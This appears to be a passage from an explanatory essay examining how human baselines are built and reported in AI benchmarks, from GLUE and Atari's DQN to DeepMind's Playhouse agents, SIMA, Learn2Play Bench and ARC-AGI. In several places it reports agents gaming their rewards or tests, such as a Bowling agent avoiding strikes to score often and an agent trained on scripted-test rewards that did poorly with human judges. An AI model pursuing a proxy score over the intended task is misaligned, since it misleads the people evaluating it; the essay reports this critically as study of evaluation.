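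Cowley and colleagues tried the procedure on a task in which the player sees a single example of a new kind of object and must then recognize others. They used computer-generated shapes so that people could not draw on experience, and showed blurred reminders so that memory mattered less. They analysed data from 134 people, paid about $15 an hour, with 50 responses per trial. On easy trials, people recognized the new kind 95.8% of the time, compared with 54.4% for the algorithm. On hard trials with kinds that both had seen five times, the algorithm led by 79.6% to 71.9%, a reversal that a single average would have hidden.

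### A lower bound, if labelled as one

The GLUE and SuperGLUE baselines can be defended against much of this criticism. Nangia and Bowman called their GLUE figure a conservative estimate, meaning that people with more training would probably do better. They wanted to know whether models still had room to improve on GLUE, and a low estimate is enough for that, because if workers with 20 practice examples beat every model, the models can still improve.

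Crowd workers' scores are a lower bound on what well-prepared people can do, so a model that scores below them also falls short of well-prepared people, but a model that scores above them may still fall short. Wang and colleagues wrote only that models had passed "non-expert humans" on GLUE. Describing the same result as "human" or "superhuman" performance omits that qualification.

The bound also applies only to skilled or well-trained people. A majority vote may score higher than one ordinary worker, and a score from a sample of 100 items may be too high by chance. Readers would know what a model had beaten if the human score had a label such as "majority of five crowd workers after 30 practice examples, on 100 items".

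### From questions to agents

Most of these criticisms apply equally to interactive agents. A faulty program for checking whether an agent finished a task distorts scores just as a wrong answer key does. Small samples, mismatched tasks and unreported pay weaken any human baseline. An agent can also learn the quirks of a test environment, as a model can learn those of a dataset.

Five people can each label a sentence in seconds, but paying five people to attempt a task that takes hours is expensive, so baselines for agents tend to rest on fewer people. Researchers also cannot take a majority vote over five different sequences of actions, so they have to choose another statistic.

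People also learn while they work. GLUE's workers did much of their learning in a separate practice round, whereas someone playing an unfamiliar game discovers the rules during the test. The player's score therefore depends on both how fast they learn and how well they eventually play. Researchers can reset an agent between games, but a person brings experience from the first game to the second.

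The interface also matters more for interactive agents than on a reading test, where people and models get the same text. Firestone points out that game-playing systems have had a constant view of the whole map and faster reactions than any person. A win under those conditions may be due as much to the interface as to strategy.

Finally, an agent's task often has several valid outcomes. SQuAD had a mild version of this problem with "monsoon trough", and handled it by scoring each response against the closest of several reference answers. Nobody can list every acceptable way to tidy a room or plan a trip, so a person or a program has to judge the result. A judge that accepts only the expected outcome will fail some people who did the task properly, which lowers the human baseline.

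## Atari games: one professional tester as the human level

Video games became popular in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error from rewards, because the software counts the points without a human judge. Since 2013 researchers have shared a simulator for games on the Atari 2600, a home console from the 1970s. The usual human baseline for these games comes from *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2015). The paper's agent, the deep Q-network (DQN), learned 49 games from the screen image and the score, using the same algorithm and settings for each.

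### The tester's two hours of practice

One professional games tester supplied the human score for every game, so the baseline does not measure how much players differ. The tester practised each game for about two hours, then played about 20 episodes of at most five minutes each. The human baseline is the average score over those episodes. The simulator ran at the console's normal speed of 60 frames a second. The tester could not pause, save or reload, and played with the sound off because DQN received no sound.

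DQN played 30 episodes of each game, each also lasting up to five minutes. Mnih and colleagues scored it with the floor-adjusted ratio, which sets random play at 0% and the tester at 100%. They counted 75% or more as comparable to the tester, and DQN reached that threshold on 29 of the 49 games. An agent could therefore count as "human-level" with only three quarters of the tester's lead over random play.

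Two games from the published results show how wide the range was. In Breakout, the player bounces a ball to knock bricks out of a wall. DQN averaged 401.2 points, the tester 31.8 and random play 1.7:

(401.2 − 1.7) / (31.8 − 1.7) ≈ 13.27, or 1,327%

DQN had learned to dig a tunnel at the side of the wall, so that the ball bounced around behind it and destroyed bricks unaided. In Montezuma's Revenge, the player explores a maze and has to make a long series of correct moves before earning any points. The tester averaged 4,367, while DQN and random play both scored nothing:

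(0 − 0) / (4,367 − 0) = 0%

Breakout alone adds 27 percentage points to DQN's mean human-relative score over 49 games. If DQN had only matched the tester on Breakout, its mean would have been 25 points lower and its median would have been unchanged. Matching the tester on Montezuma's Revenge would have been far harder for DQN but would have added only 2 points to the mean.

An agent's mean score can be above the tester's level of 100% while its median is below it. Wizwand's *Game Playing on Atari 2600 human starts 49 games (test)* lists results for games that begin from positions a human player had reached. DQN has a mean of 122% and a median of 47.5% there, and its successor, Double DQN, has a mean of 273.1% and a median of 88.4%.

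### Unequal conditions

DQN trained on each game for the equivalent of 38 days of play, about 450 times as long as the tester practised. But the tester had a lifetime of experience to draw on. Toromanoff and colleagues point out that people already know to climb ladders and avoid skulls, whereas an agent has to learn this from the score. A later agent, Bigger, Better, Faster, learned from two hours of play per game, about as long as the tester practised, and still beat the human baseline on average, according to The Decoder.

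Reaction time favours the agent. The simulator normally waits for the agent to choose before advancing. DQN chose an action on every fourth frame, or 15 times a second, with no delay between seeing and acting. Mnih and colleagues estimated that a person can press the fire button about 10 times a second at most, so they limited the random player to that rate. The limit made little difference. With a random player acting 60 times a second, DQN's normalized score changed by more than 5% in only six games, and DQN was far ahead of the tester in all six.

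*Physical Atari* (Javed, Modayil and colleagues, 2026) describes a setup in which the game keeps running while the agent chooses an action. A camera films the screen and a robot moves a real joystick. The delay from image to joystick movement is about 165 milliseconds, similar to a human reaction time, and the game advances about ten frames in that time. Choosing an action with a neural network would add to the delay. These measurements can't establish how much of DQN's lead came from instant reactions, but a comparison on such a setup would at least give DQN and the human tester similar reaction delays.

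Some differences in what the players saw favoured DQN and some the human tester. The researchers merged successive frames so that objects the console draws only on alternate frames stayed visible to DQN, but they shrank the picture to 84 by 84 pixels and removed the colour. During training, DQN also received the number of lives it had left.

To keep learning stable, Mnih and colleagues trained DQN with every gain in score counted as 1, whatever its size, but tested it on the actual game score. Toromanoff and colleagues report that in Bowling, an agent trained this way learns to avoid strikes and knock pins down one at a time. The human-relative score therefore compares a tester who was trying to get a high score with an agent that had learned to score often.

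An agent can also exploit the simulator's predictability. Because the same actions always lead to the same result, it could in principle memorize a winning sequence and replay it without looking at the screen. Mnih and colleagues varied the start of each episode to make this harder. A later remedy, *sticky actions*, makes the game randomly repeat the agent's previous action, usually with a probability of 25%. This disrupts memorized sequences, but an agent that responds to the screen can recover.

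### World records and longer games

Toromanoff and colleagues changed both the human baseline and the rules. They took world records for 58 games from Twin Galaxies, a website that collects them, and used them as the 100% level. They tested Rainbow, an agent that combines six improvements to DQN. Their stricter rules add sticky actions, withhold information about lives and let the agent use all 18 joystick actions in every game, including useless ones.

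| Human baseline | Rules | Time limit | Rainbow's median | Rainbow's mean | Games above baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tester | original | 30 min | about 200% | about 800% | – |
| World records | original | 30 min | 4.20% | 24.10% | 2 |
| World records | stricter | 5 min | 2.35% | 14.86% | 0 |
| World records | stricter | 30 min | 2.61% | 17.09% | 1 |
| World records | stricter | none | 2.83% | 24.54% | 3 |

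Nearly all of the fall comes from the new human baseline, because the first two rows use the same Rainbow scores. The median world record is about 4,400% on the tester's scale.

The time limit matters most in easy games such as Atlantis and Enduro. An agent that never dies in these games earns points roughly in proportion to time, so it scores about six times as much in 30 minutes as in five. Dividing a 30-minute agent score by a five-minute human score can therefore make the agent look about six times better than it is. Time limits also hide differences between agents, because several reach the highest score possible in the time allowed.

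Toromanoff and colleagues removed the time limit because people had set the records over several hours, so limiting the agent would have been unfair. They ended an episode early only if the agent went five minutes without a reward. The extra time raised Rainbow's median only from 2.61% to 2.83%, because in most games the agent died early or got stuck repeating one behavior, such as collecting the same reappearing bonus in Bank Heist until the game ended.

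A world record is the best result among an unknown number of enthusiasts, who chose their game and may have practised it for years. It is a suitable baseline for claiming that an agent is better than any person, which is one natural reading of "superhuman". But it is a poor guide to whether an agent plays as well as an ordinary player, because 3% of a world record may still be a good score by most people's standards.

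### What Agent57 showed

In 2020, DeepMind's Agent57 beat the standard human baseline on all 57 games. *A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari* (2021) disputes the description of this result as superhuman and proposes world records as the baseline instead. In a game where the record is 4,400% of the tester's level, a figure from Toromanoff and colleagues, an agent that just beats the tester has covered about 2.3% of the distance from random play to the record. Agent57 scored far above the tester on many games, but beating the baseline on all 57 requires only a slightly higher score on each.

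The result also doesn't show that Agent57 learned as quickly as a person, or that it would keep its lead with human reaction times.

### The case for keeping the old baseline

Atari researchers went on using the tester's scale although, as *GDI* (2021) acknowledges, it may underestimate what people can do. They had a good reason. When two agents play the same game, the human score cancels out of the comparison:

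[(A₁ − R) / (H − R)] ÷ [(A₂ − R) / (H − R)] = (A₁ − R) / (A₂ − R)

A researcher who wants to know whether agents improved between 2015 and 2020 can use a weak player's score as the human score H, as long as H stays the same from one paper to the next. Publishers of IQ tests, by contrast, update their norms because users want to know how someone compares with people today.

The argument is weaker for averages over many games. The average weights each game's points by 1/(H − R), so games the tester played badly count more, and a different tester could change which agent has the higher mean. If a paper publishes raw scores for every game, anyone can recompute its results with another baseline, as Toromanoff and colleagues did for Rainbow.

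A fixed baseline is also of little use if the evaluation rules change. The stricter rules cut Rainbow's median score by 1.59 percentage points on the world-record scale, almost as much as the 1.8 points that separate Rainbow from DQN under the same rules. A reader comparing papers that use different rules could mistake the effect of the rules for a difference between the agents.

The human scores have also changed. The tester averaged 9.3 in Pong in 2015, but the reference table researchers now share lists 14.6. With random play at −20.7, an agent that scores 15 gets 119% using the older figure and 101% using the newer one.

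### AI GameStore: the median of online players

Benchmarks from 2026 use larger reference groups but choose very different people for them. In *AI GameStore*, Ying, Truong and colleagues (2026) had a language model write simplified versions of 100 popular phone and computer games, then played and corrected them. They recruited 106 people through Prolific, a website for paid research studies. Each person played ten randomly assigned games once, for two minutes each. Each game therefore had about ten or eleven players, and their median score counts as 100.

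The human players in AI GameStore were playing nearly for the first time, whereas the Atari tester had two hours of practice. An agent that scores 100 on AI GameStore has matched a typical beginner's performance in the first two minutes of play.

The best of seven models scored 8.5. The game paused after every second of play so the model could think, and the models took 12 to 18 times as long as people to finish. Slow reactions do not seem to explain the low scores, because the models did about as badly on puzzles and turn-based games that need little quick coordination.

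The 8.5 is a geometric mean, the hundredth root of the product of the scores for all 100 games. This limits the effect of a few very high scores, but a single zero would make the whole result zero, so Ying and colleagues raise every score below 1 to 1. Suppose a model scores 30 on two thirds of the games and 0 on the rest. Its ordinary mean is 20, and its geometric mean under this rule is 9.7. With a minimum of 0.1 instead of 1, the geometric mean would be 4.5. The tested models made almost no progress on 30 to 40% of the games, so their headline scores depend considerably on the choice of minimum.

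By October 2026, a newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had scored above the human median on *VISTA*. Using a harness that let it look back at earlier screens, it scored 120, 149 and 140 in three runs on the benchmark's ten public games. The developers could not rule out that those games were in the model's training data. The other 90 games are private, so they are a better test of whether the result generalizes.

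### Learn2Play Bench: the best students

*Learn2Play Bench* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) compared agents with much stronger players. Its 20 text games have hidden and often counterintuitive rules. In one, stealing a colleague's lunch leads to promotion, but hard work does not. Players get five or ten attempts at each game so they can learn from earlier ones. Between 21 and 30 paid college students played each game, with extra rewards for the highest scores.

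Every score is a percentage of a reference score for the game. In 14 of the 20 games, the reference score is exact, backed by a proof or a solver program. An agent's score therefore does not depend on who the students were, and people's scores appear as separate points on the same scale. The main measure is the player's best attempt. The strongest agent, Claude Opus 5 in the Claude Code harness, scored 81.8.

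| Students counted in each game | Their score | Agent's ratio to it |
|---|---|---|
| Best one | 84.3 | 0.97 |
| Best three | 79.1 | 1.03 |
| Best five | 75.1 | 1.09 |
| All | 43.6 | 1.88 |

Li and colleagues conclude that top human players reach higher peaks than the agents, but this is true only of the first row. That row can combine scores from up to 20 different students, because the researchers picked the best student separately for each game. For the agent, they averaged the peaks of three independent trials instead of picking the best one. The closest human equivalent is the average over all students, and the agent's score is nearly twice as high. The agent's score would probably rise too if the researchers ran 21 to 30 trials and counted only the best.

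The comparison also depends on whether it uses each player's average or best score. The agent averaged 62.3 over all attempts, and the top students averaged 53.5. Li and colleagues found that students varied their strategies more than agents did, and suggest that this explains the students' higher best scores. The prizes may have contributed, since a reward for the highest score makes a risky attempt worthwhile even if it usually fails.

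The students could not use code or AI tools, while agents could write programs to work out the rules. This mattered in Model Auditor, a game about predicting the outputs of an unknown machine. One agent solved systems of equations to check its theory. The two best students ran 40 and 17 tests in their first attempts and none in their last. Li and colleagues could not tell whether the students had lost interest, become frustrated or decided they already knew the answer.

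## DeepMind's virtual-world agents: 75 and 92 per cent of human success

From 2020 to 2022, DeepMind's Interactive Agents Team built agents for settings like the Playhouse, a simulated home where human players and agents walk around, handle objects and type messages to each other. People there make requests such as "Bring food to the table so that we can eat". Atari games compute scores automatically, but no program can reliably judge whether a player has carried out a request like this, so the team had people judge the agents. It reported that its 2021 agent reached 75% of the human success rate, and its 2022 agent 92 or 93%.

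### Setters and solvers

The work began with *Imitating Interactive Intelligence* (2020), which used a two-player game set in an earlier version of the house. One player, the *setter*, sees a prompt such as "Ask the other player to lift something", looks around and types an instruction based on the prompt. The other, the *solver*, tries to carry it out. The setter ends the game once the solver has succeeded or clearly cannot, and otherwise it ends after two minutes.

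The human players were contractors from Google's internal labelling platform, who earned a fixed hourly rate whether or not they succeeded. They sat in two groups, could not see the other group's screens, and did not know who their partner was. They swapped roles every half hour and changed partners every hour, so most of them probably knew the controls well. They played 610,608 games and took 28 seconds on average to carry out an instruction.

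The agents learned from recordings of these games by predicting what the human solver would do next. The human baseline came from the same recordings, so the agents were compared with the people they had learned to imitate. Agents trained this way copy bad play as well as good, and the team noted misspellings, clumsiness and lapses of attention in its data.

### What the 75% refers to

*Creating Multimodal Interactive Agents with Imitation and Self-Supervised Learning* introduced a stronger agent, MIA, trained on longer games with about four instructions each. To test it, people played the setter and MIA played the solver. The setters were to give the sort of instructions they gave to human partners, and they did not look for the agent's weaknesses or try to make it misbehave. After each interaction, the setter recorded whether the agent had succeeded.

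In the body of the paper, MIA's success rate is "over 70%", which the team equates to 75% of the rate for people in similar positions. But the abstract has MIA succeeding with people "75% of the time". The human rate implied by the first version is

H = A / 0.75 = 0.70 / 0.75 ≈ 0.93

If MIA had succeeded 75% of the time, the same formula would give a human rate of 100%. In the 2020 study, however, raters passed 93.27% of people's attempts to follow instructions. The abstract therefore seems to present the ratio as if it were a success rate.

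Mistaking a human-relative score for a success rate matters little here, because the human rate is close to 100%. It would matter more on harder tasks. If people succeeded 60% of the time, an agent at 75% of the human rate would succeed 45% of the time.

MIA failed almost 30% of the time and people about 7%, so MIA failed at least four times as often.

### The 2022 agent

Imitation alone gives an agent no way to tell a good move from a mistake. For *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), DeepMind had people watch recorded games and mark the moments when the solver made progress or went wrong. They made 5.1 million marks on 364,690 recordings.

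The team used the marks to train a reward model, which assigns a value U to everything that has happened in a game up to a given moment. If t₁ is an earlier moment and t₂ a later one, the model's probability that a person would prefer the situation at t₂ is

σ(U(t₂) − U(t₁))

where σ converts any number into a probability between 0 and 1. A positive mark between the two moments trains the model to raise this probability, and a negative mark to lower it. The agent then practised in replays of old games, in which the setter's recorded actions ran again while the agent acted freely. Its reward at each step was the increase in U.

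In live games with human setters, the new agent succeeded 89% of the time. The paper gives this as 93% of the human rate in some places and 92% in others. The two versions imply different human rates:

| Stated share of human success | Implied human success rate | Implied human failure rate | Agent's failures relative to people's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 93% | 95.7% | 4.3% | 2.6 times |
| 92% | 96.7% | 3.3% | 3.4 times |

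A difference of one percentage point in the success ratio changes the failure ratio by about a third. Rounding adds more uncertainty, since an agent rate reported as 89% could be between 88.5% and 89.5%, and the two stated shares could also be off by half a point. Together, these rounding errors allow a failure ratio from about 2.1 to 4.8.

Sampling error is probably a smaller problem for the agent's own rate. *Evaluating Multimodal Interactive Agents* (2022) reports that the team's live evaluations averaged about 2,200 games per agent, with 3.5 instructions per game, which makes about 7,700 judgements. If these were independent, the 89% would have a standard error of 0.4 percentage points. The true error is somewhat larger because each setter makes many of the judgements.

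The agents' failure rate fell from almost 30% to 11% between the two papers, a drop of nearly two thirds. The implied human success rate also rose, from about 93% to 96 or 97%. The 2022 agent would have scored about 95% relative to the 2021 human success rate.

### The setter as judge

A setter knows what they meant by an instruction, but an outside rater has to guess. In one game from 2020, a setter looking at a red toy aeroplane asked the solver to lift "the object next to the magenta table". The solver lifted a blue keyboard that was also next to the table. The game counted as a success because the keyboard matched the description, but a setter who had wanted the aeroplane could reasonably have marked it as a failure.

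Setters also choose the tasks, and the team found that they give somewhat easier instructions to less competent agents. This inflates a weak agent's human-relative score. Suppose an agent carries out 80% of easy requests and 50% of hard ones, while people carry out 98% and 90%. If half of the requests given to each are hard, the agent succeeds 65% of the time and people 94%, a ratio of 0.69. If setters give the agent only a quarter hard requests but still give people half, the same agent's success rate rises to 72.5% and the ratio to 0.77.

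Tests with cooperative setters can also fail to reveal real differences between agents. In 2022 the team compared its usual training method, which replays recorded setters, with one in which another AI agent played the setter. The resulting agents did about equally well in live games, but the one trained with the artificial setter did significantly worse on scenarios from games in which people had deliberately set difficult tasks, such as "Make a row on floor with 3 books and 3 potted plants". The 92 or 93% figure therefore applies to ordinary requests from cooperative people, and is weak evidence of how the agent would do with people who push it to its limits.

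The judges may also have known which solvers were human. The 2021 and 2022 papers describe no attempt to hide this from setters, and even without being told, a setter might recognise an agent from its movements or replies. An agent's score would rise if judges made allowances for a machine and fall if they expected it to fail. Neither paper tests for these effects.

Judging from recordings makes blinding easier, but the recordings can still reveal whether the solver is a human or an agent. In the 2020 study, the setter ended human games soon after the solver succeeded, while agents playing with a replayed setter carried on for the full two minutes. The team showed raters at most 60 seconds after the instruction, which reduced this difference but may not have removed it. A better test would have mixed recordings of human and agent solvers and stopped them all at the same point after the instruction.

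### Live games and recordings

In the 2020 study, the best agent succeeded 59.0% of the time with a live human setter and 57.0% with a recorded one. Raters judged both sets of games from recordings, so the difference does not come from live judging. The team suggests that a live setter could react to the agent, for instance by keeping out of its way. The test with recorded setters left out two kinds of task, handing over an object and doing two things in a row, because a recorded setter cannot respond.

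Two percentage points is a small difference, so a replayed setter seems to be an adequate substitute for a live one when requests are simple. It can't test a conversation, because a recording can't answer if the agent asks which ball the setter means.

When several people rated the same game, an individual rating matched the majority verdict about 88 to 92% of the time. Disagreement on that scale matters most for the human baseline, because people rarely fail. Suppose people appear to fail 4% of the time and an agent 11%, but two percentage points of each figure are successes wrongly marked as failures. The true failure rates are then 2% and 9%, so the agent fails 4.5 times as often as people instead of 2.75 times.

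### Scripted tests

The team also wrote six tests that a program could score. A typical one tells the solver to put one object near another and counts success if the two come within a metre of each other. *Imitating Interactive Intelligence* gives results for people and for the best agent:

| Test | People | Agent | Agent's ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go near an object | 84% | 69% | 0.82 |
| Lift an object | 93% | 79% | 0.85 |
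| Put one object near another | 65% | 37% | 0.57 |
| Name an object's colour | 73% | 57% | 0.78 |
| Say whether an object is in the room | 80% | 72% | 0.90 |
| Count objects | 85% | 28% | 0.33 |
| Average | 80% | 57% | 0.71 |

The agent averaged 57% on the scripted tests and had the same success rate when people rated its recorded games. Human players averaged 80% on the scripted tests but more than 90% when rated by people. The agent therefore reached 71% of the human level on the scripted tests and at most 63% in the human ratings. The tasks differed somewhat between the two tests, which may account for part of the gap.

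People probably lost points because their idea of success differed from the program's criteria. They received no feedback during the test, so they could not learn that an object had to rise more than a metre to count as lifted, or that picking up the wrong object first meant failure. Open-ended questions caused a similar problem in 2021. A script written to accept "blue" may reject "cyan" or "sky blue". Correcting the scoring of the counting test afterwards could change results by up to 30%.

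The test with the highest ratio asks whether an object is in the room, and it is also the easiest to pass by guessing because the answer is always yes or no. An agent with no vision scored 56%. Subtracting that score from both the best agent's 72% and the humans' 80% lowers the ratio from 0.90 to 0.67.

In 2022 the team trained one version of its agent directly on the rewards from the scripted tests. It did well on those tests, but poorly when people judged its behaviour in 162 scenarios drawn from real games. According to the team, this was because it could not generalise to the variety of things people ask for. Anyone who compared it with people on the scripted tests alone would have greatly overestimated it.

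### The Standardised Test Suite

Live evaluation is slow, so the team developed a compromise, the Standardised Test Suite. Its first version had 160 scenarios from recorded games between people, ten in each of 16 categories. The simulator replays a game up to a chosen point, usually around the time of the instruction, then the agent takes over. The agent attempts each scenario ten times. People watch the recordings and mark each attempt as a success or a failure. This takes less than a sixth of the human time that live evaluation needs.

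*Evaluating Multimodal Interactive Agents* compares how well several measures reproduce agents' ranking in live games. The rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree perfectly, was 0.81 for the test suite and 0.64 for the scripted tests. It was 0.46 for the agent's accuracy at predicting human actions, the quantity that imitation training improves.

These correlations concern only the order of the agents, and a test that ranks agents well can still underrate people. The average human annotator scored about 73% on the suite, far below the 93% or more that the live results imply, while expert players scored close to 100%. By the time of the paper, the best agents had roughly matched the average annotator, so their score was about 100% of the average annotator's but only about 73% of the experts'.

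To find out why people did so badly, the team reviewed 100 human attempts that annotators had marked as failures:

| Reason | Attempts |
|---|---|
| The player did not attempt the task | 25 |
| The player was clumsy or inattentive | 19 |
| The player ran out of time | 13 |
| The player could not control the character | 2 |
| The annotator was too strict | 15 |
| The answer was ambiguous | 15 |
| The annotator marked a success as a failure | 11 |

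In a quarter of the failures, therefore, the person didn't try. If the 100 attempts are typical, these cases make up about 7% of all human attempts, and leaving them out raises the human average from 73% to 78%. An agent that scored 73% would then drop from 100% of the human level to 93%. Poor elicitation has a large effect here, and a much more direct one than in the experiments on paid IQ tests, where participants at least took the test.

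Another 41 human failures were judging errors. Correcting the human score for these would be unfair unless the agents' failures received the same review, because the same kinds of annotators judged both. Annotators can also pass attempts that should fail. When the team tested annotators on recordings with known answers, they were right almost 90% of the time, averaged over successes and failures.

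Live games also required agents to act in real time, but the suite, like most Atari tests, did not. The team's best agent at the time was too large for live evaluation.

The 2022 feedback paper reports one result above the human average. The team trained an agent to build towers, collected feedback on its attempts and trained it again. After the second round, it scored better than people on a version of the suite devoted to towers. Beating the average contractor at stacking virtual objects with a mouse and keyboard is a real achievement for an agent. However, the review of human failures found that players often had trouble rotating objects and balancing them on top of one another, so a practised player might still do better than the agent.

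### SIMA: expert players who fail

DeepMind then moved from its own simulated house to commercial video games. Its first SIMA agent, published in 2024, followed short instructions such as "Go to the campfire" across many games. It received the screen image and used keyboard and mouse controls, as a human player would. On tasks from the space game No Man's Sky, expert players succeeded 60% of the time, while SIMA succeeded 34% of the time.

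The human rate is far lower than in the Playhouse, and this affects which agent seems closer to people:

| Agent | Agent's success | Human success | Ratio of successes | Ratio of failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIA, 2021 | just over 70% | about 93% | 0.75 | at least 4 |
| Playhouse agent, 2022 | 89% | about 96–97% | 0.92–0.93 | 2.6–3.4 |
| SIMA in No Man's Sky, 2024 | 34% | 60% | 0.57 | 1.65 |

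SIMA is the furthest from people by the ratio of success rates and the closest by the ratio of failure rates. Neither ranking is much evidence of which agent is more capable, because the tasks are so different. When experts fail 40% of the time, even an agent that never succeeds fails only 2.5 times as often as they do. In the Playhouse in 2021, such an agent would have failed about 15 times as often as people.

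We also need to know why experts fail 40% of the time before using their 60% success rate as a standard. An agent that matched them would be showing skill if the tasks are difficult, but the match would mean less if experts fail because the time limit is short or the judging is strict. The review of failures in the Playhouse found both of these causes even on simple household requests.

### SIMA 2 and the effect of time limits

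The successor, described in *SIMA 2* (2025) by Google DeepMind's SIMA Team, is built on a version of the Gemini language model. It can reason about a goal, talk to the user and plan several steps ahead. The team trained it largely on recordings of human play in seven commercial games and three research environments, including the Playhouse. It receives no hidden information about the game's state. The team reports that it "substantially closes the gap with human performance".

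The size of that gap depends partly on time limits. The human baseline for SIMA 2 includes some practised players who worked under the agents' time limits and some who did not. Some limits were as short as three seconds, in which a person had to read the instruction, find the right object or menu on the screen and act. In the 2021 Playhouse data, by comparison, people spent an average of 39 seconds on each instruction.

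Using the same time limit for both sides shows who does better under the conditions of the test. But a short limit can cause many people to fail a task that any practised player could do with more time. The human baseline then measures speed as well as skill, and the agent's human-relative score rises without any change in the agent. Without the limit, the baseline shows whether people can do the task at all. The right choice depends on how the agent will be used. A companion in a fast combat game has to act within seconds, while a player who asks an agent to gather wood may not mind if it takes a little longer.

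Suppose practised players succeed at 90% of tasks without a time limit and 70% with one, while an agent succeeds at 63% with the limit. The agent's success rate is 90% of the human rate under the same limit and 70% of the human rate without one. If a report gives both human rates, readers can see how much of the agent's apparent closeness to people is due to the time limit.

### First-time players

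DeepMind also tested SIMA 2 in two games it had not trained on. One was ASKA, a game about building a Viking village, which first became available in June 2024. The other was Minecraft, with 50 combat, mining and crafting tasks from the MineDojo benchmark. People playing for the first time succeeded on about 19% of the MineDojo tasks and 32% of the ASKA tasks.

These baselines are low. A hypothetical agent with a 15% success rate would reach 79% of the newcomers' level on MineDojo and 47% in ASKA, while still failing 85% of the time in both. It would probably score far lower relative to practised players, as agents did in GameWorld and on the Playhouse test suite.

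First-time players are a natural comparison for an agent in an unfamiliar game, though the two bring different knowledge to it. SIMA 2 had never trained on playing Minecraft, but Gemini had learned from a great deal of writing about it. The SIMA Team chose MineDojo partly to see how far the agent could draw on that knowledge. A newcomer may never have read a Minecraft guide but, like the Atari tester, can draw on everyday experience. ASKA is a better test of unfamiliarity because it is recent, though it shares resource gathering, crafting and combat with SIMA 2's training games.

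The small number of tasks adds uncertainty. If a player tries each of the 50 MineDojo tasks once and succeeds on 19%, the 95% confidence interval extends about 11 percentage points either way. The developers ran the agent from 15 starting configurations of each task, or 750 attempts in all, but repeats of the same task narrow the interval less than new tasks would.

The SIMA Team warns against comparing the agent's results directly with those of the human players. The first-time players' results are more useful as a measure of how hard the tasks are. They show that people new to the game normally fail most of the MineDojo tasks, which readers could not tell from the agent's success rate alone.

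## ARC-AGI: what "solvable by humans" and "100 per cent" mean

Like DeepMind's tests of first-time players, the ARC-AGI benchmarks give people tasks they have never seen. But the benchmarks' designers discard tasks that too few people can solve, then report that humans can solve 100% of the rest. The ARC Prize Foundation, founded by François Chollet and Mike Knoop, runs the benchmarks to measure how far AI is from learning new skills as efficiently as people do.

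### ARC-AGI-2: two solvers per puzzle

Each ARC-AGI-2 puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, in which an unstated rule turns the first grid into the second. The test-taker must work out the rule and apply it to one or more new grids. *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) describes testing candidate puzzles on 407 people, who worked alone at computers in a conference room. Each person received $115 to $150 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for every puzzle solved.

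A puzzle passed if at least two people solved one or more of its test grids within two attempts. About a third of the candidates had several test grids, so a puzzle could pass without anyone solving all of them. Chollet and colleagues add that two testers completed each puzzle in the three evaluation sets, so this rule may have made little difference there.

The 100% is a count of puzzles with at least two solvers. It is not any tester's score, since each person tried only a small share of the puzzles. The same study yields several lower figures for human success:

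| Human figure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| 100% | Final puzzles that at least two people solved |
| 75% | Successful attempts on the final puzzles, averaged by puzzle |
| 66% | Successful attempts on test grids, with every attempt counted equally |
| 62% | Successful attempts on all candidate grids, including many that the researchers later rejected |
| about 53% or lower | Successful attempts on the semi-private set |

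The last figure matters most for comparisons with AI because the foundation ranks models on the 120 puzzles of the semi-private set. It comes from an outside reading of a chart in the paper, which gave an average of about 4.8 solvers for each of those puzzles. About nine or ten people tried each puzzle, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Technical Report*, so the average success rate was roughly 48 to 53%. The 75% figure is probably higher because it includes the public training set, where the researchers put puzzles that most people found easy. Epoch AI's *ARC-AGI-2* gives an average human score of 60%.

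OpenAI's GPT-6.2 scored 95.8% on this benchmark in November 2026, according to ARC Prize's *Results*. That is slightly below human level if human level is 100%, and about 1.8 times human level if it is 53%.

*ARC-AGI-3* reports that people take about 300 seconds on average to solve an ARC-AGI-2 puzzle, compared with about 30 seconds for an ARC-AGI-1 puzzle. The 100% figure, which is not any one person's score, still makes ARC-AGI-2 look easier for people, because the two people who tried ARC-AGI-1's private puzzles individually scored 97% and 98%.

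The two-solver rule can also let through puzzles that few people can solve. If only one person in ten can solve a puzzle, there is still a 26% chance that at least two of ten testers will solve it. Puzzles that pass by luck also inflate the human success rate, because the rate is calculated from the same attempts used to select the puzzles. Testing the selected puzzles on new people would remove this bias.

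### The human study for ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 replaces the puzzles with 135 small turn-based games on a 64-by-64 grid. The player gets a few keys and sometimes a pointer, but no instructions, and has to discover the rules and the goal. Each game has at least six levels, which the player must clear in order. The foundation has published 25 of the games and withholds the other 110, including a semi-private set of 55 that it uses to test commercial models.

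The foundation recruited members of the public in San Francisco for 90-minute sessions. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports a base payment of about $130, plus $5 for each game solved. Participants played in a first-run condition, and nobody told them that the study concerned AI. The post reports 458 participants and the paper reports 486, over 414 candidate games.

About ten people tried each game, and a game qualified if at least two of them cleared every level. The developers revised or dropped the others. As with the puzzles, "100% solvable by humans" is therefore true of any game the foundation accepts.

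The foundation excluded sessions in which participants made little effort. Such sessions can badly distort a baseline, as they did in DeepMind's simulated house. Excluding them is reasonable if the foundation identified them by signs of low effort, such as long idle periods, but would inflate the baseline if it identified them by poor results.

Some of the remaining participants probably gave up early. Participants received the $5 for finishing games and had 90 minutes for the whole session, so someone stuck on a hard game could earn more by moving to an easier one. Unsuccessful attempts lasted a median of 5.9 minutes, compared with 8.1 minutes for successful ones.

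### How often people finished

ARC Prize published the number of attempts and successes for each of the 25 public games. In total, 145 of 342 attempts succeeded, or 42%. One game, lp85, accounts for 54 of the attempts but only 15 of the successes. The rate is 45% without lp85, and also 45% if all 25 games are weighted equally.

All ten players finished the game r11l, while two of 14 finished bp35. In 15 of the 25 games, fewer than half of the players finished. The paper calls the entry requirement an "easy for humans" threshold, which overstates how easy a game like bp35 is. However, many of those who failed came close. In bp35, four more people cleared eight of the nine levels.

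The foundation made the public games easier than the private ones for both people and AI. The human success rate on the semi-private games, which determine a model's official score, is therefore probably below 42%.

### Relative Human Action Efficiency

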